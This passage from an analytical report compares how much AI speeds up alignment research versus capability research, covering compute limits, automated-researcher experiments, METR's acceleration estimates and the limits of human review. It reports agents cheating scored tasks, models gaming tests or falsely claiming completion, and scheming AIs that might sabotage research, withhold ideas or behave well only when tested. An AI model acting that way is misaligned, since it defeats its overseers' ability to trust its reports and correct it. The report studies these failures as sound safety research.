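AI labour has been growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They also think AI will help most with capability work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently. Some of these gains are tightly limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite could only double its speed.

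But safety research can also need a lot of compute. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that the field needs ways to turn large amounts of compute into greater honesty and better monitoring, and that this will take many rounds of experiments. Carlsmith gives a case where the need could be severe. If ordinary pre-training produced scheming models, safety researchers would have to try different kinds of pre-training, which Wehner considers the area most short of compute.

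### Whether labour can replace compute

The argument also fails if capability researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder. They might choose experiments more carefully, for instance, or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this is possible. They combined research compute *K* and labour *L* into a single quantity of research effort *F*:

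$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however much labour the company adds. Greenblatt's conversion corresponds to σ equal to 1, where extra labour always helps but by less and less.

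Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that would suggest the two are good substitutes. The first version of their model gave a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour can replace compute quite easily.

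Their second version measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Frontier models had grown so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This version estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without more experiments.

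The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently, but the second version of the model depends heavily on that distinction.

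Readers raised other objections when Whitfill and Wu posted the work online. One pointed out that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. When Whitfill and Wu roughly corrected their first version for this, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the boundary. Another reader suspected that the companies were not dividing their spending between staff and compute as the method assumes, since Anthropic seemed to spend more on compute even though extra researchers would probably have helped it more. A third noted that the model treats all labour as alike, whereas faster or cleverer researchers might replace compute even if more researchers could not.

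Whitfill and Wu have since joined Cunningham and colleagues in calling the findings inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill instead inferred compute's importance from its share of OpenAI's research spending. They put compute's exponent at about two thirds, which leaves about one third for labour, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55. With that exponent, 5.3 times the serial labour would make algorithmic progress only 1.7 times as fast.

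Even if compute limits how much AI labour can speed up research, that limit might be high. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson examines a formula in which labour and compute are moderately poor substitutes. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would improve software about 30 times as fast as today. One reader distrusted the formula because someone in a world whose only computer was an abacus could have used it to conclude that modern chips would speed up AI progress only about fourfold.

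AI researchers might also find ways round a shortage of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better predictions from small experiments, more efficient experiments and a shift towards methods that need less compute. Any of these would help capability research more than alignment research, because capability research has the greater shortage of compute.

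### What a low ratio would cost

Suppose capability research speeds up 10 times and safety research 3 times. Suppose also that progress in each field grows with the square root of the compute it gets, including compute for both running copies of AI researchers and running experiments. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same square-root assumption for capability research.

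To keep the old balance, safety research must speed up by another factor of 10/3 relative to capability research. With square-root returns to compute, this takes (10/3)², or about 11 times as much compute relative to capability research. If safety started with 5% of research compute, the developer would need to raise its share to about 37%. The share itself doesn't have to rise elevenfold, to about 56%, because moving compute to safety also slows capability research.

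In general, if the safety share starts at *s*<sub>0</sub> and λ is the power that governs returns in both fields, the new share *s* satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_0} \times \left(\frac{1}{r}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The table starts from a safety share of 5% of research compute and gives the share that would keep the old balance.

| Speedup ratio | Share needed if returns do not diminish | Share needed with square-root returns |
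|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 1% |

These shares cover only research compute. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, safety gets 5% of all compute, capability research gets 50% and customers use the other 45%. If customers kept their 45%, a ratio of 0.3 would require 29% of all compute for safety and 26% for capability research.

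Confusing the two kinds of speedup would cause a large error in the safety share. If 10 and 3 described the output of each AI researcher copy instead of the pace of progress, square-root returns would shrink the gap between the two fields, and the developer would need a safety share of about 15% instead of 37%.

The 5% starting point may itself be too low.

### The premises that matter most

Two premises seem to matter most in Wehner's scoring. Better feedback favours capabilities by about 1.2 points in his weighted average, and the need for compute favours safety by about 1.1. These almost cancel, so most of the gap between the two fields comes from smaller factors such as engineering, scheming and money. The fields would have tied if he had given compute a weight of 5.4 instead of 2.5.

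AI could be a good deal less useful to safety researchers than to capability researchers without pushing the ratio below 1, because AI progress also depends on compute. By Greenblatt's conversion, if AI sped up capability researchers' serial labour 5.3 times, the pace of AI progress would double. For safety research to keep up, AI would have to speed up safety researchers' labour only 3.5 times if safety research had the same exponent on labour as capability research, and 2.4 times if it depended more on labour, with an exponent of, say, 0.8.

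A ratio of 0.3 with a tenfold speedup in capabilities is hard to reach on these assumptions, because capability researchers would need about 130 times their current serial labour. Greenblatt is willing to use the formula only for increases of up to thirtyfold. Safety researchers would need only four to seven times their current serial labour to go three times as fast. But if labour can readily replace compute, capabilities could speed up tenfold with far less labour, and a modest difference in how well AI does the two kinds of research would be enough to produce a low ratio.

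The compute argument offers the least reassurance in a very fast takeoff, when a developer most needs it. A severe compute shortage would hold back capability research, but it would also slow takeoff and give safety researchers more time. If takeoff is very fast anyway, capability researchers must have found a way around the shortage, and safety research would have lost much of its advantage.

The other important question is how much of the necessary safety work experiments can settle. Carlsmith thinks developers will need new conceptual research to reach safe superintelligence. He is cautiously optimistic that they can build AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances, and could then use those AIs to find better ways to judge conceptual work. If he is right, the ratio could start fairly high and stay there. If developers must solve the conceptual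 problems before they can build such AIs, or cannot trust the AIs' answers to them, the ratio could be low just when developers have the most AI labour to assign.

The compute question is easier to investigate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute, which they recognise would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Companies could ask the managers of their safety teams the same question to find out whether safety research needs less compute than capabilities research.

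## What automated researchers have achieved so far

Some evidence now exists on both halves of the speedup ratio. For safety, Anthropic researchers have had teams of AI agents work on alignment problems and compared the results with human work. For capabilities, Anthropic and METR have estimated how much of Anthropic's research AI does and how quickly Anthropic's models improve.

### Safety problems with a score

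Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves, and in the experiment a weak model stands in for the people. The weak model teaches a stronger one by showing it answers that the weak model considers good. If the stronger model only imitates its teacher, it ends up no better. Ideally, it learns what the teacher was aiming at and does as well as it would have with perfect teaching.

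The score, called the performance gap recovered, measures where the stronger model lands between these two outcomes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the stronger model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a result of 75% recovers three quarters of the gap.

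Two human researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. People chose the problem and how to score the results, but the agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a common forum.

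Copies working in parallel can also easily duplicate each other's work. Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools. Agents with these hints recovered more than four times as much as the humans, while agents without them quickly settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt the agents' progress badly.

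*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten faults in AI models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of earlier research, write up a training method and try it on a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

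The score combined three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these results. With two benchmarks, for example, a method that closed 40% of the gap on one and 10% on the other would score 20%. A method that made no progress on one of the benchmarks would score zero overall. The agents could not train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the program rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

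The agents made progress on all ten faults but did not eliminate them. In one comparison on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% of the gap, compared with 17% without the forum where agents shared results. In another, it closed 29%, compared with 21% without the survey of earlier research. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

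The April agents developed their methods on chat tasks with a small model, and these methods transferred unevenly to other tasks and models. When Anthropic applied the best method to new tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. It tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so this failure is not conclusive. But Anthropic also observed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had been given.

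The August results generalised better. For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it every time. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When an AI auditor invented new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better for almost every fault. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

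Most of these models were far smaller than the ones companies sell. In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

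This is the best evidence so far that a current model can help align a stronger successor. However, the final comparison used the same kind of audit that the agent was optimising for, which probably inflates its result. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains in any of their experiments would survive extensive later training on other tasks.

Some of the safety gains may have come with a loss of ability. In the main experiments, scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check for lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

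### How the agents compared with people

For the August study, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, had published on a relevant fault and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. For three of the faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for lost ability. For the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea.

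The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. They could see how their ideas performed and revise them dozens of times, which the people could not do. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, and luck tends to inflate the highest of many noisy scores. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. The April researchers could revise their methods, but there were only two of them and they had one week.

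The difference in cost is more convincing. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour running each agent. At those rates, five agents cost about $960 for the full 48 hours, less than one researcher's eight-hour day, although this leaves out the chips used for training.

Human guidance also added little. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Research taste may matter less when an agent can try many ideas with little effort and a score shows which ones work.

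Neither study measures how much AI speeds up safety research. That would require comparing how long people and AIs take to reach the same result, and nobody knows how long the two researchers in the April study would have needed to recover 97% of the gap. In the August study, the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to match an idea that took a researcher at most eight hours, so they were hardly faster. But the agents' time included running experiments, while the researchers only had to propose an idea. The agents' advantage was that they cost little and kept improving after they had overtaken the researchers.

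Some agents also tried to cheat. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and told the stronger model to choose it, bypassing the teacher. In August, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised plans that broke the rules. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

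### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic has published a measure of how widely it uses AI in capability research. Campbell (2026) reported the company's September estimate in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, Anthropic sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, such as designing experiments and repairing broken training runs, and rated Claude's part in each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result.

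The share of tasks that Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully automated. Claude models helped produce the ratings behind these figures, so Anthropic compared them with ratings from its staff. Claude's and the staff's ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. When two staff members rated the same task, their ratings matched exactly only 35% of the time.

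The scale comes from Epoch AI, which has separately rated 62 tasks at leading AI companies. It judges that AI typically leads in writing code and launching training runs, while people still choose what to work on, what to release and how to allocate compute. If so, people still decide how much compute safety research gets.

A share of tasks does not measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% represented working time and Claude reduced that time to nothing, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, provided nothing else changed. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower if approving Claude's work takes a long time or experiments have to wait for chips.

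Other measurements from Anthropic suggest large gains on particular tasks. In one test, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, although Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

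Models' research judgement has improved more slowly. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked models to suggest a better next step. Another AI, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice over the researcher's 51% of the time when the model was the best one of November 2025, and 64% of the time when it was Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers in general.

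### Whether capability progress has sped up

METR studied the overall pace of progress, which is closer to what is needed for the speedup ratio. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

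They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 points a year since. That is a 1.9-fold increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

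Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Globaia says this lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has been catching up. If competitors' earlier models were tuned more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4 would be too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

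METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. The gain comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

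Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed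 Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) converts METR's finding into a labour speedup, much as Greenblatt does. She first estimates that AI would have to make researchers four to nine times as fast to account for the finding. She then raises this to perhaps ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and later ones take more work. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra did not work on METR's study and considers her figure very uncertain.

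The acceleration may also have been a single jump rather than a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme point out that METR's data fit both explanations. If the jump came from one larger training run, they estimate that the real speedup was a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

METR studied only Anthropic, and other leading companies may not have sped up as much.

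### Tasks that need judgement

METR has also tested models on some work that resembles the harder parts of safety research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

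Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These two tasks are directly relevant to how AI labour should be divided between alignment and capabilities. Designing evaluations is a large part of testing for dangerous capabilities, which Wehner ranked as the safety area that AI would speed up most easily. Assessing philosophical arguments is close to the conceptual research that Carlsmith considers hardest to judge. Two tasks are a small sample, but the results suggest that AI is not yet as good at some of the work safety researchers need as it is at coding.

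### What this implies for the speedup ratio

Based on METR's findings, the AI Futures Project estimates AI's contribution to capabilities research at Anthropic as a factor of about 1.7. There is no comparable figure for safety, and nobody appears to have measured both kinds of research on the same scale. The most impressive safety results come from problems with a score, which are easier to automate. Capabilities research has had similar successes on scored problems, such as the 52-fold speedup of the training program, but these have led to a much smaller gain in overall progress. Comparing the April agents' fourfold lead over two people with METR's factor of two therefore doesn't show that AI helps safety more than capabilities.

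How much AI speeds up safety research depends on the mix of work involved, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI makes solving scored safety problems ten times as fast and doesn't speed up other safety work, and that safety researchers need both kinds of work in fixed proportions. Safety research would then go 1.7 times as fast if scored problems had taken up 46% of researchers' time before AI. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, scored problems would need to have taken up only 27% of their time for the same overall speedup. The ratio at Anthropic could therefore be above or below 1, depending on quantities that nobody has published.

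Anthropic's safety researchers seem to be using AI labour heavily. In one week of July 2026, safety received 12% of the compute that AI researchers used, twice its share of all research and development compute. These shares show how much AI labour is used but not what it achieves. A better test would rate safety and capability tasks separately on Epoch AI's scale, then give people and agents the same problems and let both revise their work.

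The ratio could also change as models improve. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to see them reliably. Each August agent could score about 30 methods in two days because a training run took half an hour. If each test took two days, 30 tests run one after another would take two months. Running them in parallel would be faster, but the agents could not use one result to design the next experiment.

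## When more AI labour does not buy more safety

The calculations so far assume that extra AI labour always adds something to safety research, even if each addition achieves less than the last. That assumption fails if people can't check the extra work fast enough, if they have no good reason to trust it, or if the work also makes AI more capable.

### The limit set by human review

Suppose people must do or check a fixed part of a research project themselves. Call this part *h*, as a share of the time the project took before AI, and suppose AI does the rest *m* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

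$$\frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{m}}$$

The speedup can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *m* becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which originally described how much extra processors can speed up a program. Unlimited AI labour gives at most a tenfold speedup if people keep 10% of the work, and at most about 3.3-fold if they keep 30%.

| Part of the work people keep | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | AI does the rest 100 times as fast | Unlimited AI labour |
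|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Giving safety a larger share of AI labour achieves little once the work people still do is what mostly limits progress. Suppose people keep 10% of a safety team's work and AI does the rest 10 times as fast as people would. If doubling the team's AI labour also doubles the speed of the AI's part, the team makes 31% more progress. If AI was already doing its part 100 times as fast, doubling its labour adds only 4%.

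Capability research has the same kind of limit, but people may need to do less of the work themselves because benchmark scores can replace some of their checking. If people still do 10% of capability work and 30% of safety work, the speedup in safety research approaches one third of the speedup in capability research as AI labour grows. Moving more AI labour to safety would barely change this, because both fields would already have more AI labour than their reviewers could keep up with.

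Anthropic warned in June 2026 that human review would hold back AI development if people could not review code as quickly as Claude writes it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has already become the bottleneck, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so AI review can catch bugs that people miss, but the test doesn't show how much human review a company could safely drop.

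The part of the work that needs people may be shrinking. On the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. However, a session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did the task without needing correction, so the figure already depends on AI evaluation.

The proportions also aren't really fixed. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, as Kwa assumes, and researchers always needed code and other work in the same proportions, even instant coding could at most have doubled their code output. At Anthropic it rose eightfold, so either people changed their mix of work or AI sped up the other half too. Some of the extra code went to jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would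 have taken a person four years. Safety teams could likewise run many cheap experiments in place of some careful human thought. Human thought is harder to replace when the purpose is to get a human's judgement, as when a company decides whether to deploy a model.

Carlsmith suggests another way around the limit. AIs could continue their research while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. This removes the wait, but it relies on people finding problems in time, and the AIs may have built a good deal of further research on a faulty result before anyone notices. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the volume of AI-written research to push reviewers into checking it too quickly, which would keep the research moving but let more errors through.

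### Why AI researchers might do poor work

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith aims for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He thinks such AI should be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and very useful for building one.

An AI could be capable enough and still do poor work. If people train it on their approval, it may learn to cheat on tests or tell them what they want to hear. It may also produce work that they don't know how to judge. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples from 2026 models given impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

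A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues aims of its own, is a more serious problem. It might sabotage its research or hold back good ideas. Careful checking can catch bad work, but it can't recover an idea that the AI never offered. In Carlsmith's analogy, an employer needs much stricter checks on an employee who may be trying to ruin the company than on one who may only want good performance reviews. A scheming AI could also work hard on capability research and hold back only on alignment, so good capability results would be weak evidence of its honesty in alignment research.

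Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could learn string theory and check the contents, or could find out who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it, though most people do some of both.

Judging AI researchers' work means reading it and repeating the experiments, perhaps with help from other AIs that break the task into smaller pieces or argue about the work's flaws. Carlsmith is unsure how much such help can achieve. He doubts that a large team of untrained people could assess new research in string theory, even if they watched AIs debate it.

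Judging the process means studying the AI itself, using interpretability and observing its behaviour in many situations. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy problems and see whether it stays reliable on harder ones that they can still check. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on problems they can't check. But a scheming AI could deliberately behave well in these tests, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well the developer can rule out scheming.

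### Whether an unaligned AI can help align its successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people could ever verify what such AIs told them. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, he points out that people concerned about AI spent ten years unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, although both were honest. If AIs did the research, people would have to judge the arguments of "aliens who are possibly lying". Some critics also think any AI able to do science at the level of top humans would scheme by default. If so, the developer could not trust its AI researchers until it had solved much of the problem it wanted them to work on.

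Carlsmith replies that the first useful AI researchers may not be schemers. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected the first AI researchers to resemble those models if they arrived soon. Alignment research may not require an AI with long-term goals, because developers could give each AI a limited task with a short-term target. These AIs would also only need to be about as good as top human experts, so their work should be much easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

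If early automated researchers tend to scheme, developers might still detect and prevent it. If they can't, the remaining option is to get useful work out of AIs that may be scheming, while checking that work thoroughly and closing off other ways for the AIs to do harm. Carlsmith says this prospect "should scare us" and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

Carlsmith's optimism depends largely on the order of the work. Developers would first automate alignment experiments, whose results are easier to judge, and then use that labour to get better at judging conceptual work and detecting scheming. Experiments also make sabotage harder. Einstein could have withheld his best ideas, but he would have had more trouble convincing watchful physicists of a false theory they could test. Carlsmith concludes that people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but that failure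 is worryingly plausible.

This answers the worry about lying AIs better than the worry about honest mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AIs schemes. In the version they consider, each generation of AIs helps estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming, and developers use the estimate to decide whether to deploy that next generation. Training rewards the AIs for work that reviewers approve, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

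Sound studies can also lead to a false conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a new model has an even chance of being a schemer, and each of ten studies would miss a schemer half the time but would never flag a model that isn't scheming. If the studies err independently and all ten find nothing, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. If they share one assumption, so that either all of them miss the problem or none does, it falls only to a third, and a thousand more studies built on that assumption would not lower it further. Copies of a single AI model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so a developer that adds copies may get many more studies without learning much more about whether the new model is safe.

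In most sciences, later work corrects widely accepted mistakes. For example, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, because the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned AI already in use. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if the approach suddenly stopped working.

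Carlsmith agrees that any argument for an AI's safety is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement, but he is hopeful that people can do this for the first automated AI researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgement of such evidence has systematic flaws, and that there has been little progress in training AIs to judge it better. Results on scored problems don't settle this disagreement, and Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

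### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research helps capability researchers too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is the best-known example. Alignment researchers helped develop it to teach AI what people want. In 2022, OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method then became standard in making commercial chatbots.

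Current safety research also overlaps with capabilities research. A method for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge could help a company train AI to plan business strategy or look for cancer treatments. Carlsmith describes this kind of oversight as clearly central to capability research. Some people worry that interpretability will help developers build stronger models by showing them how current ones work.

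Carlsmith doesn't think safety researchers should hold back much to avoid advancing capabilities. Companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project probably adds little, and its safety benefits can easily outweigh what it adds. Safety teams can also use AI labour once it exists without making it arrive sooner. He would even speed up some applications that are especially useful for safety, mainly where they overlap little with general capability research.

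The argument from small additions is weaker for a developer that gives safety a large share of its labour. Suppose a fifth of safety labour also helps capability research as much as labour assigned to capabilities does. Out of 100 units of labour, a 5% safety share then adds one unit to the 95 assigned to capabilities. A 40% share adds eight units to the 60 assigned to capabilities, an increase of 13%. To keep a 40-to-60 ratio of safety to capability labour once this extra labour is counted, the developer would need to assign about 43% to safety. If half of safety labour had this double use, the developer would need to assign 50%.

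These corrections are modest, but they assume that the benefit to capabilities is proportional to the labour. A single method that removes a major obstacle, as human feedback did for chatbots, could advance capabilities far out of proportion to the labour it took. A developer would do better to avoid or postpone such projects than to try to offset them by giving alignment a higher share of the labour.

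### When to raise the share and when to slow down

Giving safety research a larger share of AI labour works best when that research is short of labour and people can easily check the results, as in many experiments on known faults. An ordinary degree of overlap between safety and capabilities research is also a reason to raise the share somewhat.

If human review is the constraint, a developer should spend more of alignment's existing share of AI labour on checking. If people do 10% of a team's work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast, the total speedup is 9.2. Doubling the team's AI labour would raise this to 9.6, while halving the part that needs people would raise it to 16.8. If the team had to spend half of its AI labour to halve that part, the speedup would still be 14.5.

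Bowkis and colleagues propose having one AI condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to review, and another AI test the condensed version by trying to predict the original conclusions from it. They would also test AIs' judgement on finished research projects whose outcomes are known but which the models had not seen in training. A developer has to run checks like these before it relies on AI reviewers, because otherwise the reviews would be untested work too.

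If nobody can tell whether the AIs' safety work is sound, a higher share mostly produces more work of unknown quality. The developer then has reason to slow down. If a plan comes to depend on scheming AIs, Carlsmith would first look for a different plan, such as holding back capabilities. Slowing down also helps when human review is the constraint. Stretching a six-month period to a year doubles the hours the same reviewers have, so they can check twice as much work. For the team in the example, doubling the safety share would add only 4%.

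## What companies have pledged and what they spend on safety

A developer can state its safety share as a fraction of its total compute, research compute, research budget or research staff, and the percentage depends on which it uses. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on compute, $3 billion of it for research. If its safety researchers use $180 million of that research compute, safety gets 2% of total compute and 6% of research compute.

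Suppose the company also pays its research staff $1 billion a year, including $150 million to those who work on safety. Its whole research budget is then $4 billion, and safety gets $330 million of it, or about 8%. If safety researchers earn the same on average as other researchers, they make up 15% of the research staff. The company could therefore truthfully give safety's share as 2%, 6%, 8% or 15%.

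The share of staff working on safety will become a less useful measure as AI does more of the research. If spending on research compute tripled to $9 billion, while the staff stayed the same and safety kept its 6% of research compute, 15% of the staff would still work on safety, but safety's share of the budget would fall to about 7%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track their researcher headcount, how they divide their compute, and what share of their research spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people.

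### OpenAI's 20% pledge

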